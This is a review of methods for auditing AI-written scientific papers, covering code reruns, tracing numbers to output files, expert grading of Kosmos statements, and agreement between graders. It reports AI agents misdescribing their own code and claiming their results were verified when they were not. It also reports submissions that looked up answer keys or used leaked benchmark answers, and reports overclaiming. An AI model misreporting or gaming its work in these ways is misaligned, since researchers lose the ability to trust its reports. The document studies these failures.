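Rerunning the code did not catch every misleading paper. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, only 3% above the rerun's average of 3,214. It described an algorithm called STAR that estimates costs with a quick approximation and spaces out the database transactions most likely to conflict. The submitted code instead ran the full simulation every time and grouped a different set of transactions together. A reader who built STAR from the paper would therefore have built a different algorithm from the one that produced the score.

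A DeepScientist paper passed the score check with 0.697 on a problem about arranging tables so that a language model can reuse earlier computation. Its code reordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows, so values no longer lined up under the right headings. The scoring program counted rows and characters but didn't check the columns. AI-Researcher and ScientistOne each produced a paper whose code did the same.

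The audit should have flagged all three papers for breaking rules, but it counted a violation only if at least three of five language-model judgments found one. AI-Researcher's paper met that threshold, but DeepScientist's got two votes and ScientistOne's got one, so the table's zeros for those two systems are undercounts. Meng and colleagues checked every reported score failure and rule violation by hand but did not estimate how many the audit had missed.

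The one ScientistOne paper that failed the method check described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but its code was a fixed routing procedure that never called one. In *Science One Framework*, their summary of the audit for Google's research website, Meng and Pfister (2026) used this phrase as an example of how the competing systems misdescribe their code. The auditors built one of the systems, which is a reason for caution about the results. Even so, 14 matching papers against three or five is a large gap, though AI-Researcher's 12 comes close.

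This kind of audit would be harder for Kosmos, because a biological dataset doesn't come with an official scoring program. An auditor could rerun a notebook and compare the output with the report, but would need another way to decide whether the analysis was right.

Jr. AI Scientist produced 18 papers, six from each of three published papers, and its developers compared papers with code by hand. An author who knew the original work well read the text, results and code, then picked the best paper in each group of six. An automated reviewer also scored all the papers. In one group, it gave the chosen paper 6 out of 10 and gave others 6.25 and 6.50, but the developers found more invented numbers and claims in the higher-scoring papers. The automated reviewer saw only the manuscript, so it could not check which numbers were real.

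The developers also had software convert some of the result files directly into tables for the paper, which considerably reduced copying errors.

### Linking each number to an output file

Checking hundreds of papers by hand takes too long, so some evaluators record or work out which file each number came from.

In *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study by Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to output files. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every one they tested.

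That is reassuring about copying and arithmetic, but the recomputation started from the saved outputs without checking them. Some agents mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors (which a service returns when it receives too many requests) as a "collapse" in AI's ability to improve itself. Every number in such a plot could have a valid link in the ledger.

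A number can also come from the wrong file. *Beyond fabrication* investigates this with papers from *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent scientific papers. A language model audited the 135 results for integrity, including whether the numbers and methods matched the agents' files, and only 21 passed. (The pass rate depends on the judge. On a sample of 30 papers, a different model passed twice as many.)

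People then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed somewhere in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. An evaluator who only searched the files for each number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these errors.

*Beyond fabrication* therefore introduces a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result file. The score is the number of shared words divided by √(a × b), where a is the number of distinct words in the two places combined and b is how many of those words appear around the number in the paper. If a sentence has six relevant words, a file entry has four and they share three, then a is 7, b is 6 and the score is 3/√42, or about 0.46. The checker repeats the calculation for ten decoys, which are slightly different numbers in the same sentence.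 It certifies the real number only if it scores at least 0.12 and scores higher than every decoy.

For example, one paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker certified it because it matched the value 0.87487, labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That number appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the checker did not certify it because the best match was a configuration setting. The human annotators agreed with both decisions.

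Overall, the annotators could trace 78 of the 85 numbers that the checker certified. But the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers it examined, and the annotators could also trace most of the uncertified numbers they checked (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A missing certificate is therefore a reason to look more closely, but very weak evidence of an error. A language model with the same evidence found more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

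An agent's assurance that its results are correct is no substitute for repeating the analysis. In one transcript from *Into the Unknown*, an agent said that its paper had passed all 19 integrity rules and that every number now traced to a saved log. The benchmark's annotations label this message "lenient self-verification".

The 936-agent study provides some evidence of how much reading the code helps. The agents ran a journal whose referees read only the text of submissions. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. During an outage, the journal's agent editor instead read the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program, for example, looked up the answer key. After the editor's warning, another agent inspected its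 own submission and found that benchmark answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, a result that was no longer significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major (49%) and by 24 of the 120 they had called minor (20%).

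Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported the study's finding that the agents produced more rigorous research than humans. Maier explains that two Gemini models made this comparison by reading the text of 202 agent papers and matched human preprints, without running any code. On average, they rated the agent papers about two points higher for rigour on a ten-point scale. Yet all 21 text-only judging set-ups tried in the same study failed a basic test involving text with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured replication process. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

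## Checking literature statements against published papers

A literature statement has no dataset for a grader to reanalyse. Mitchener and colleagues told the Kosmos graders to search the scientific literature themselves and ignore the papers the report cited. Each grader submitted a mark and an explanation that was supposed to cite specific papers.

Experts grade a statement Supported if the literature supports it, Refuted if it does not, and Unsure if the statement is ambiguous or impossible to evaluate, or if the literature on it is completely inconclusive. Under a lenient rule for statements with several parts, one obviously wrong part makes the whole statement Refuted, but a statement can still be graded Supported if the literature is inconclusive on some of its parts.

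Graders can mark a statement Refuted either because the literature contradicts it or because it is merely unproven. Suppose a report claims that zinc thins the shells of snails. One grader finds three experiments in which zinc had no effect on shells, and another finds no experiments on shells. Both can mark the statement Refuted, although the second could also choose Unsure. Graders marked 23 of the 28 literature statements (82.1%) Supported and 5 Refuted, but Mitchener and colleagues do not say how many of those 5 the literature contradicted.

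It's also hard to be sure that evidence is missing, because the grader may have overlooked the right paper. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge*, measured how well scientists search. Nine people with, or working towards, a PhD in biology or a related field answered multiple-choice questions about obscure findings, each ideally found in only one paper. They had about a week, could use any online tool except AI, and earned more for correct answers. They got 67.7% of all the questions right, and 73.8% of the ones they chose to answer. The researchers made these questions hard to look up, so the Kosmos graders probably had an easier task on average, but some Kosmos statements are just as specialised.

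### A supported statement with a missing source

The example of a supported literature statement is "ASPN-mimic peptides attenuate SMAD2/3 phosphorylation". ASPN is short for asporin, a protein that some cells release into the surrounding tissue. Asporin blocks TGF-β1, a signalling molecule involved in scarring and the spread of cancer. When TGF-β1 reaches a cell, the cell attaches phosphate groups to the proteins SMAD2 and SMAD3, which pass the signal on. So the statement means that short imitations of asporin weaken this signal.

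The grader explained that experiments had shown the effect in both breast cancer and heart tissue, and gave two references. But both references are to the same paper, with its identifier written in two ways.

That paper, *Asporin Is a Fibroblast-Derived TGF-β1 Inhibitor and a Tumor Suppressor* (Maris, Blomme and colleagues, 2015), is about breast cancer. In human and mouse breast cancer cells treated with TGF-β1, a synthetic fragment of asporin reduced the phosphorylation of SMAD2, but only when the researchers mixed the fragment with TGF-β1 for an hour before adding them to the cells. This condition is missing from both the Kosmos statement and the grader's explanation.

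The missing source may be *Asporin, an extracellular matrix protein, is a beneficial regulator of cardiac remodeling* (2022), since its abstract also uses the phrase "ASPN-mimic peptide". In mice, the peptide prevented scarring of the heart under high pressure and reduced the damage from an interrupted blood supply. According to the abstract, asporin itself weakens TGF-β signalling, but it doesn't mention SMAD2 or SMAD3. A reader would have to check the full paper to see whether the peptide changed their phosphorylation in heart tissue.

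"Supported" is probably still the right mark, because the breast cancer experiments are enough to back such a general statement. But this is one of only six graded statements that Mitchener and colleagues chose to print, and anyone who opened both links would have noticed the mistake. This suggests nobody checked the graders' references closely. An evaluator could ask graders to copy the passage that supports each mark, so a second person can check it quickly.

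### A refuted statement that depends on two words

The refuted example is the statement about carnosine, a small molecule found in muscle and brain, and its "specialized roles at the bilayer", or cell membrane. The metals it binds, such as iron and copper, speed up the oxidation of fats. The molecules it supposedly removes are "secondary non-aldehyde reactive species" that form when arachidonic acid, one of the fats in the membrane, oxidises. (Aldehydes are among the harmful products of this process.)

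The grader accepted the metal binding but objected to the words "specialized" and "non-aldehyde". Carnosine dissolves in water, so it probably helps by keeping metals out of the membrane, and it also protects proteins away from membranes. The grader also thought carnosine mainly removes aldehydes, and found little evidence that it removes anything else. They admitted that they might be reading too much into "specialized", but would have refuted the statement over "non-aldehyde" anyway. The printed explanation cites no papers.

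Some published work is consistent with the grader's assessment. *Physiological Roles of Carnosine in Myocardial Function and Health* describes carnosine as water-soluble and able to bind copper, zinc and iron. *The Carnosine–HNE Michael Adduct as a Redox-Active Species* describes how carnosine traps several aldehydes from oxidised fats and sugars.

Two other papers suggest the grader's second objection is too strong. *Carnosine, Small but Mighty* lists removing peroxyl radicals, which are not aldehydes, among the ways carnosine works. *Effect of Carnosine in Experimental Arthritis and on Primary Culture Chondrocytes* cites evidence that carnosine reacts directly with superoxide, which isn't an aldehyde either. The same paper cites a study suggesting that metal binding, the one role the grader accepted, contributes relatively little to carnosine's antioxidant effect.

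These papers don't clearly support the Kosmos statement. Superoxide is not a breakdown product of arachidonic acid, and it's debatable whether peroxyl radicals count as "secondary", because they form early in the oxidation of fats. The statement is more specific than this evidence, but "obviously wrong" seems too harsh for the part about non-aldehydes. A grader who had found these papers might reasonably have marked that part inconclusive and based the final mark on the word "specialized".

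The word "specialized" also makes the statement about carnosine much harder to check than the one about asporin. One good experiment can show that a peptide weakens a signal. To show that carnosine has a specialized role at the membrane, a grader has to compare what it does there with what it does in the rest of the cell, and may need to read dozens of papers. A system that left out words like this would probably get more Supported marks, even if it had read the same papers.

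### Checking the cited paper instead

Graders can also open the paper that a report cites and check whether it supports the statement. This is usually faster than searching the literature, because the grader knows where to look. The two methods can give different results, since the cited paper may support a statement that other papers contradict, or fail to support one that other papers confirm.

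Suppose a report states that zinc slows the growth of young snails and cites a paper by Smith. The table gives an invented example of each possible result.

| | Other papers agree with the statement | Other papers disagree with the statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Smith's paper supports the statement** | It passes both tests. | It passes the citation check but fails the open search. Smith found slower growth, but five larger experiments did not. |
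| **Smith's paper does not support the statement** | It fails the citation check but passes the open search. Smith studied only adult snails, but other researchers found the effect in young ones. | It fails both tests. Smith studied adult snails, and nobody has found the effect in young ones. |

Skarlinski and colleagues found an example of a statement that would pass only the citation check. A 1985 paper reported that the protein GBP is found only in the cytosol, the fluid inside a cell, of human fibroblasts. Later research found that proteins of this kind can also be in other compartments and on membranes. A report that repeated the 1985 finding as fact would match its source but conflict with newer papers. The statement "In 1985, researchers found GBP only in the cytosol" would pass both checks.

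ContraCrow is an AI system that extracts claims from a paper and searches the literature for contradictions. In 93 randomly selected biology papers, it flagged 6.85% of the 3,180 claims it extracted. Experts reviewed 100 of the flagged claims and agreed with the system on 70% of them, which implies that other papers contradict about 4.8% of all the extracted claims. An AI-written report could therefore cite biology papers perfectly and still occasionally make statements that other papers contradict.

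Skarlinski and colleagues call their count of contradictions a lower bound, presumably because ContraCrow could have missed some. But the count could also be too high, because the experts who reviewed the 100 claims had read the system's reasoning. In a test with 30 claims, experts saw the same excerpts from papers but not the reasoning. They agreed with ContraCrow on only 60% of the claims, compared with 76% agreement among themselves.

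The Kosmos graders used an open search, so their marks don't show whether the citations in the reports are good, or even whether the cited papers exist. Meng and colleagues checked that separately in their Chain-of-Evidence audit.

### WikiCrow: an earlier test with human-written text mixed in

Skarlinski and colleagues worked at FutureHouse, and several of them later worked on Kosmos. Their 2024 paper also describes how experts graded WikiCrow, a system that writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes.

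WikiCrow relies on PaperQA2, a literature-search agent that turns a question into keyword searches and splits the papers it finds into passages. A language model summarises the most promising passages and scores their relevance, and the agent can follow citations from useful papers to find more. PaperQA2 then writes an answer from the best summaries, citing a source for each part. WikiCrow runs PaperQA2 separately for sections on topics such as a gene's structure and its role in disease, then combines the results into an article.

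To test WikiCrow's AI-written articles, Skarlinski and colleagues sampled 500 statements from Wikipedia articles on 240 genes, leaving out stubs. They paired each statement with one from the WikiCrow article on the same gene, gave all the citations the same numbered format and shuffled the statements. Four paid experts graded them without knowing which ones an AI system had written. The experts had to work through their lists in order, so they couldn't pick out the easy statements, and they finished 375.

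The Kosmos evaluation had no comparison of this kind, so nobody knows how many statements from human-written reports its graders would have refuted.

The WikiCrow experts judged whether each statement was correct "as cited". A true statement failed if its source did not contain the information, unless an undergraduate biology student would know it. Statements could be several sentences long, and one unsupported sentence failed the whole statement. If the expert could not access the source and no other citation was sufficient, the statement did not count.

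| Result | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |
| Precision (share of cited statements that were supported) | 86.1% | 71.2% |
| Reasoning errors | 12 | 26 |
| Attribution errors | 10 | 16 |

WikiCrow's percentages correspond to 171 statements, of which 142 were supported, 23 were cited but unsupported, and six had no citation. Its precision is therefore 142 out of 165.

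The last two rows come from Skarlinski and colleagues, who sorted the unsupported statements by cause. In a reasoning error, the text contradicts its sources, goes beyond them, or has no support in them. In an attribution error, the information is probably right, but the citation is in the wrong place or too broad, such as a link to a whole database. WikiCrow made significantly fewer reasoning errors than Wikipedia, but the difference in attribution errors could be due to chance.

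This breakdown roughly shows how much the choice of test matters. Of WikiCrow's 23 unsupported statements, 12 were reasoning errors, ten were attribution errors, and one presumably fell into the researchers' third category, true but trivial. The 11 that weren't reasoning errors would probably have passed in an open search like the one for Kosmos, which would have made the error rate 12 out of 171, or 7.0%, instead of 13.5%. But an open search might also have refuted some of the 142 statements that matched their sources.

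The results also depend on what counts as a statement. An earlier study by the same team reported lower rates of unsupported statements for both WikiCrow and Wikipedia, but it used only single sentences with one source, its Wikipedia sample favoured longer and better articles, and it had no blinded outside graders. In the 2024 study, two or more experts graded 40 of the statements and agreed on 31 of them (77.5%), so individual grades are less certain than the percentages suggest.

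WikiCrow did better than Wikipedia, but it may still be less reliable than a review by specialists. Volunteers write Wikipedia, and an article on an obscure gene may have had very few careful readers.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Several newer studies of AI-written literature reports involve experts, but use them for something other than marking individual statements.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tested deep research systems from OpenAI, Perplexity, Google and Alibaba on 100 questions about science, business and other subjects. A language model compared each claim in the systems' reports with each source cited for it. The source fully supported the claim in 71% of these pairs for OpenAI, 69% for Alibaba's Qwen, 56% for Perplexity and 55% for Google's Gemini.

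To calibrate the language model, three of the experts scored 120 other reports, and the researchers adjusted the model's instructions until its scores were close to the experts' average. On a scale from −1 to 1, the model's scores for factual support differed from the experts' by 0.29 on average. All 120 reports came from Qwen, so the model may be less accurate on reports by the other three systems. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen.

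These percentages probably make the reports look worse than they are. If a sentence says that zinc slows growth and reduces egg-laying, and cites one paper for each effect, each paper supports only half of the sentence. The model would record two cases of partial support and no full support, even though the sentence and both citations are right.

*LiRA* (2025), which presents a system for writing literature reviews, also divides the evaluation between experts and software. Experts rated the reviews' coverage, structure and relevance, while an automatic metric measured citation quality. *ReportBench* (2025) assesses factual accuracy and citation behaviour separately, which makes sense because a report can do well on one and badly on the other.

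*Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) shows why graders can't rely on a general impression. The researchers compared several versions of one review, including one that Claude wrote from papers it had selected itself. Claude's version seemed competent at first, but it discussed the papers in very general terms, and the researchers found that checking and repairing such text was slow and tedious. General statements are also easy to support, so a system could get a high accuracy rate by writing only statements that a grader couldn't refute, such as "zinc can affect snails."

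AI systems have had more trouble with specific details. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, five models extracted data from papers on Ebola, Lassa fever, SARS and Zika, and the researchers compared the results with records that epidemiologists had made for their own reviews. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of extracted details that are correct with the share of correct details that the model found. A perfect score is 1, and no model averaged more than 0.67. The AI models could usually tell whether a paper contained a mathematical model of how a disease spreads (0.87 to 0.93), but were worse at recording its details (0.65 to 0.68). The five included GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5, and newer models may well do better.

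Statements can be hard to check because one paper can give several estimates of the same quantity for different age groups, places or periods. A report might quote a real death rate from a paper but apply it to all patients when it was only for those in hospital. A grader with the paper open could catch this, but one doing an open search might find a similar number elsewhere and let the statement pass.

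### How often scientists misstate their sources

People also cite papers that don't support what they write. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that had checked about 32,000 quotations in medical texts. In this field, a "quotation" is any claim that cites a source, even if it doesn't use the source's exact words. Baethge and Jergas estimate that 16.9% of quotations are wrong (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

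About half of the quotation errors were major, meaning that they seriously misrepresented the source. These made up 8.0% of all quotations. One article, for example, stated that a memory disorder leaves a certain kind of short-term memory intact, but its sources never mentioned the disorder. Minor errors made up another 7.8%. One article referred to "42 patients" when the original paper described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Many of the studies also counted it as an error if an article cited a review instead of the original research.

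The rate of quotation errors has not improved since researchers began measuring it in the 1980s. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) reported a rate of 25.4%, which is higher than the newer estimate because of how errors were counted. Many studies report how many references they checked, but an article may cite the same reference more than once. If 20 of 100 references have an error, the rate is 20% per reference. If the article cites each reference 1.56 times on average, there are 20 errors in 156 quotations, and the rate is 12.8% per quotation. In 2025, Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of quotations wherever a study had not reported it. When they applied this method to the 28 studies in the 2015 paper, the old estimate fell to 17.0%.

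Error rates vary widely between studies. Baethge and Jergas calculate that the true error rate in a new, similar study could plausibly be from 5% to 46%. The table compares their estimate with the results for AI-written text.

| Text | What the checkers compared it with | Who checked | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical texts by people | The cited source | Researchers | 16.9% |
| Wikipedia articles on genes | The cited source | Experts | 28.8% of cited statements |
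| WikiCrow articles on genes | The cited source | Experts | 13.9% of cited statements |
| Reports from four deep research systems | The cited source | A language model | 29% to 45% not fully supported |
| Kosmos literature statements | The wider literature | Experts | 17.9% |

The Kosmos figure is very close to the one for medical texts, but the two checks differ, so the figures don't show that Kosmos cites papers as accurately as doctors do. A Kosmos grader would probably have missed the mistake about the abscesses, because finding it requires opening the cited paper. Kosmos could also fail for repeating a finding from an outdated paper, even though a doctor who quoted that paper correctly would pass the citation check.

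WikiCrow's 13.9% error rate is easier to compare with the 16.9% for medical texts, since both come from people checking claims against the cited sources. WikiCrow's graders were stricter in one way, because they could fail a statement of several sentences if a single sentence was unsupported. But they also accepted common knowledge that the source did not contain, and they graded only articles about genes. The safest conclusion is that WikiCrow's error rate was within the range researchers have found in published medical writing.

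## Judging whether interpretation statements follow from the results

For each interpretation statement, Mitchener and colleagues gave the Kosmos graders a summary of the relevant results and told them to assume the summary was correct and not to analyze any data. The graders marked a statement Supported if it was "a logically reasonable inference" from the report and the summary, Refuted if it was not, and Unsure if it was ambiguous, lacked key information or was impossible to evaluate.

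The graders were supposed to go only by the report and the summary, but nobody can judge an inference in biology without some background knowledge, and the rubric doesn't specify how much to use. Suppose a statement about the 60 lakes is that zinc harms snails, and its summary is that snail numbers fall as zinc rises. Most graders would call that inference reasonable, but a biologist might not if they know that zinc-rich lakes in the region also tend to be acidic and that acid dissolves shells.

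### An inference that held

The printed example of a supported interpretation also concerns betaine and carnosine. According to the summary, both rose only in the cooled mice and became strongly correlated there, while three other molecules that help cells control their water content did not change. Kosmos inferred that this pattern reflects "a temperature-dependent metabolic program" and not just nerve cell activation.

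The grader reasoned that the researchers had activated the same nerve cells in the cooled mice and the warm ones, so if activation alone had caused the change, it would have appeared in both groups. It appeared only in the cooled mice, so temperature must matter. The control mice lived at the same room temperature as the cooled mice, about 22 °C, but without activation. They did not show the change, so a cool room alone was not enough to produce it either.

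This step works because of how the researchers designed the experiment, and a grader can follow it without knowing much about betaine. But the design doesn't establish everything in the statement. The word "program" suggests that cells coordinate the response, whereas levels of the two molecules might rise together simply because cold tissue breaks both down more slowly.

The statement also relies on the correlation being specific to the cooled mice. That correlation appears to be the 0.910 from the data analysis example, based on six animals. With only five mice in the warm group, a standard test could distinguish the two groups' correlations only if the warm group's was below about −0.26. The printed summary does not give the warm group's correlation. The grader had to assume that the difference was real, so Supported was the right mark under the rules.

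### An inference that failed

The refuted example is the statement about membrane fats. In the summary, the average share of PUFA-PC, a group of fats that help keep membranes fluid, was 31.00% in the cooled mice, 30.63% in the controls and 29.99% in the warm mice. Kosmos called this a "modest yet coherent shift". It inferred that cells adapt to cold by remodelling their membranes rather than replacing their fats wholesale, and that this could preserve membrane function and supply the raw material for protective molecules.

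The grader agreed that these fats keep membranes fluid at low temperatures, but did not accept that a slightly higher proportion of them was enough to infer a mechanism of protection. The grader thought the change might be too small to preserve membrane function, and other changes in the membrane could cancel it out. Only some of these fats supply protective molecules, and the summary did not break them down by type.

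The grader also objected that the controls fell between the other two groups. This objection is stronger than it sounds, because the controls were closer to the cooled mice than to the warm ones. Only the cooled mice had a low body temperature, so if temperature drove the change, the controls should have resembled the warm mice. Instead, the controls and the warm mice differed by 0.64 percentage points, compared with 1.01 between the cooled and warm mice.

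The summary also described the difference as statistically significant, but if the figures after the ± signs are standard deviations, its significance depends on the test. A t-test that assumes equal variance in the two groups gives p ≈ 0.04, and one without that assumption gives p ≈ 0.07.

Another grader could have followed the same instructions and passed this statement. Graders had to assume that the summary was correct, and it already contained a mild version of the conclusion, describing the shift as "consistent with a strategic adaptation to maintain membrane fluidity". A stricter grader could have added an objection. The researchers collected the brains only at 30 minutes after activating the nerve cells, and proportions from a single moment can't distinguish remodelling from wholesale replacement.

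The statement was unsupported despite its cautious wording ("modest" and "could help"). The other statement uses the firmer "indicates", but it was supported because the experiment had a comparison group that ruled out the main alternative explanation.

### A reasonable inference from a wrong result

The graders marked 11 of the 19 interpretation statements Supported, an accuracy rate of 57.9%, with a wide margin of error because the sample is small. This rate applies only if the summaries are correct, which readers of a Kosmos report can't assume. They want to know how many interpretations are both reasonable and based on correct results.

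For a rough estimate, suppose each interpretation rests on one data analysis statement and the two kinds of error are independent. Then the share that passes both tests is 0.579 × 0.855 ≈ 0.495. If each interpretation also depends on one literature statement being right, the share falls to 0.495 × 0.821 ≈ 0.406.

The errors are probably not independent, though. Suppose that, of 1,000 interpretation statements, 855 rest on correct results and 145 on false ones, and that graders would find 579 of the 1,000 reasonable. If all 145 statements based on false results look reasonable, only 579 − 145 = 434 statements are both reasonable and based on correct results. If none of the 145 look reasonable, all 579 meet both conditions. The true share that meets both conditions could therefore be anywhere from 43.4% to 57.9%, even if both accuracy rates are exactly right.

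The figure may well be near the bottom of that range, because false results can be more striking than true ones, and a striking result makes a bold conclusion look reasonable. For example, Kosmos mistakenly reported a very strong correlation between carnosine and the membrane fats, where the grader found a weaker one. A grader might have accepted an interpretation of the reported correlation but would have found the same interpretation too bold for the weaker one.

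The figure could also be near the top of the range, because an agent that misunderstands an experiment may both analyse the data wrongly and draw a bad inference in the same statement.

The 85.5% figure may also be wrong for the results that Kosmos interprets. If it picks the most striking results from many analyses, those results will be more likely than average to be flukes. But an important result may also go through several analyses during a run, which would make it more reliable than average.

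A statement may pass both tests and still be false. For example, Kosmos's nucleotide explanation of why the cooled mice were protected could be false.

### Overclaiming

Mitchener and colleagues offer two explanations for Kosmos's weakness at interpretation. Evaluators noticed that it "tends to make excessively strong claims", and the team thinks it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. Edison Scientific also warned in its launch post, *Announcing Kosmos*, that Kosmos often pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant.

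A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter, especially in large datasets. Suppose biologists measure 10,000 snails from zinc-rich lakes and 10,000 from other lakes. Their shells average 9.9 mm and 10.0 mm long, with a standard deviation of 2 mm in both groups. The difference is highly significant (p ≈ 0.0004), but it is only 1%, so a report that called zinc a threat to the snails' survival would be overclaiming.

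This explanation only partly fits what the graders did. The rubric did not cover whether a finding was valuable, and a trivial finding can be a reasonable inference. Confusing statistical significance with value would lead graders to mark a statement Refuted only if Kosmos had inferred that a result was important because it was statistically significant, as it seems to have done with the membrane fats. Mitchener and colleagues call the explanation "likely" and do not break down the eight refuted statements by cause.

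Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses "claim drift" for the move from a claim that the evidence justifies to a stronger one that it doesn't. Li proposes that every scientific output should state both the justified claim and the stronger claim that remains unjustified. For the membrane fats, a writer might state, "The proportion of these fats was about one percentage point higher in the cooled mice than in the warm mice," and add, "This does not show that the change protects the brain." When the evidence doesn't justify a claim, a writer can collect more evidence, weaken the claim, narrow the conditions under which it applies, or present it as a possibility.

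Li's paper presents a conceptual framework and doesn't test whether this approach would make AI-written reports more accurate. This approach would at least make grading easier, because the grader could see how strong a conclusion was intended.

Another AI system shares this weakness with Kosmos. In *Closing the empirical loop*, Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues (2025) describe a system that designed and wrote up three psychology studies using data from 288 online participants. They rate its methods as comparable to those of experienced researchers but report "limitations in conceptual nuance and theoretical interpretation". Several of them work for the company that developed the system.

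One of the three studies shows what a grader can miss by reading only a summary of the results. The system found almost no relationship between the precision of people's visual memory and their spatial reasoning. It suggested that apparent links between such tasks reflect general mental ability rather than specific shared processes. But it had calculated that it needed 566 participants, and only 277 provided usable data. A grader whose summary read "the relationships were negligible" would have to assume that this was correct, and might never learn of the shortfall.

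### Whether graders agree on what is reasonable

There are no agreement figures for the Kosmos graders, so the closest evidence comes from a different kind of experiment. Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, tested an AI agent that measures quantum devices in a laboratory. In six sessions, the agent had to work out how the carbon layers in two tiny devices were stacked.

A language model extracted 151 claims from the records of these sessions and divided them into inferences from the data, decisions about what to measure, and final verdicts. The researchers split the claims into 561 smaller items, and an expert graded each item correct, partly correct or wrong. A second expert graded a subset without knowing which session each claim came from. The table shows how often the two gave the same grade.

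| Type of claim | Items that both experts graded | Same grade | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 74 | 56.8% | 0.34 |
| Decision | 51 | 78.4% | 0.53 |
| Verdict | 20 | 60.0% | 0.29 |
| All | 145 | 64.8% | 0.38 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In this weighted version, a disagreement between "correct" and "wrong" counts four times as much as one between neighbouring grades. Gomez and colleagues had predicted that the experts would agree on at least 70% of the items, but the experts agreed on fewer.

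The experts' notes suggest that they disagreed partly because they handled poor data differently. The first expert lowered the grade before considering the reasoning, while the second graded the reasoning and noted the caveat that the agent should have included. On one claim, the first expert marked three items wrong, complaining that the "fits are terrible", and the second marked all three correct.

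Under the Kosmos rubric, graders must assume that the results are right, as the second expert did. This removes one source of disagreement, so Kosmos graders may agree more often than these two experts did. But the experts also graded the same flaw differently. Both thought that one dataset was too coarse for the agent's analysis, and one marked the item wrong while the other marked it partly correct.

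The two experts also disagreed about which items they could judge. The first ruled 24 items unverifiable and the second ruled 51 unverifiable, but only eight items were in both groups. Of the 51 items the second expert ruled unverifiable, the first had marked 32 as correct.

The two experts gave very different scores to one session in which the agent worked without most of its reference material. On the claims that both experts scored, the first gave the session 0.525 out of 1 and the second gave it 0.802. But both experts scored every session with the full reference material above both sessions without it, although the second expert's smallest gap was only 0.002.

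Experts can agree even less about overall quality. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), two experts rated the overall quality of AI analyses of gene activity in lung cancer. Their ratings had an intraclass correlation of −0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39 points separating the two kinds of AI system being compared. The sample was small, and the correlation can be negative when the analyses are all of similar quality, so this is weak evidence that the experts had different standards.

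In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed comments from reviews of papers in Nature-family journals. When two scientists assessed the same AI-written comment, they agreed 87.6% of the time on whether it was correct and 94.3% on whether it had enough evidence, but only 59.3% on how significant it was. If Kosmos's main fault is misjudging which results are scientifically valuable, graders looking for that fault have to make the kind of judgment on which these scientists agreed least.

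Outright contradictions seem to be much rarer. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts read papers on whether microbes cause cancer and answered multiple-choice questions about them. Their answers contradicted each other in only four of 336 cases (1.2%), as when one expert thought the findings supported a link and another thought they refuted it. Rating scales were harder, and in 19 of 96 cases every expert gave a different rating.

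Disagreements between experts are mostly small. In the quantum-device study, about 80% were between neighbouring grades. The final count in the Kosmos evaluation had no middle grade for statements on which experts differed slightly.

### Comparing three hypotheses with random genes

A grader who has to accept the results can't tell whether a hypothesis explains them any better than chance. Nusrat and Nusrat tested this for their three Kosmos hypotheses by comparing each one with random genes or sets of genes. The p-value is the share of random choices that did at least as well as the hypothesis.

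This is a stricter standard than an ordinary significance test. The expression levels of genes in a cell tend to rise and fall together, so even a randomly chosen set of genes can predict something.

| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random choices that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity for DNA repair predicts the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
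| OGT predicts how strongly radiation turns one group of genes down | 16 breast cancer cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not supported |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation turns another group up | The same 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | 248 patients | Concordance 0.613; hazard ratio 2.46 | 1.66% for concordance; 37.4% for the hazard ratio | Ambiguous |

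The first hypothesis concerns p53, a protein that switches on other genes when radiation damages a cell's DNA. Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of five repair genes before irradiation and compared it with the rise in activity of nine p53-controlled genes six hours afterwards. Cell lines with more active repair genes showed a slightly smaller rise.

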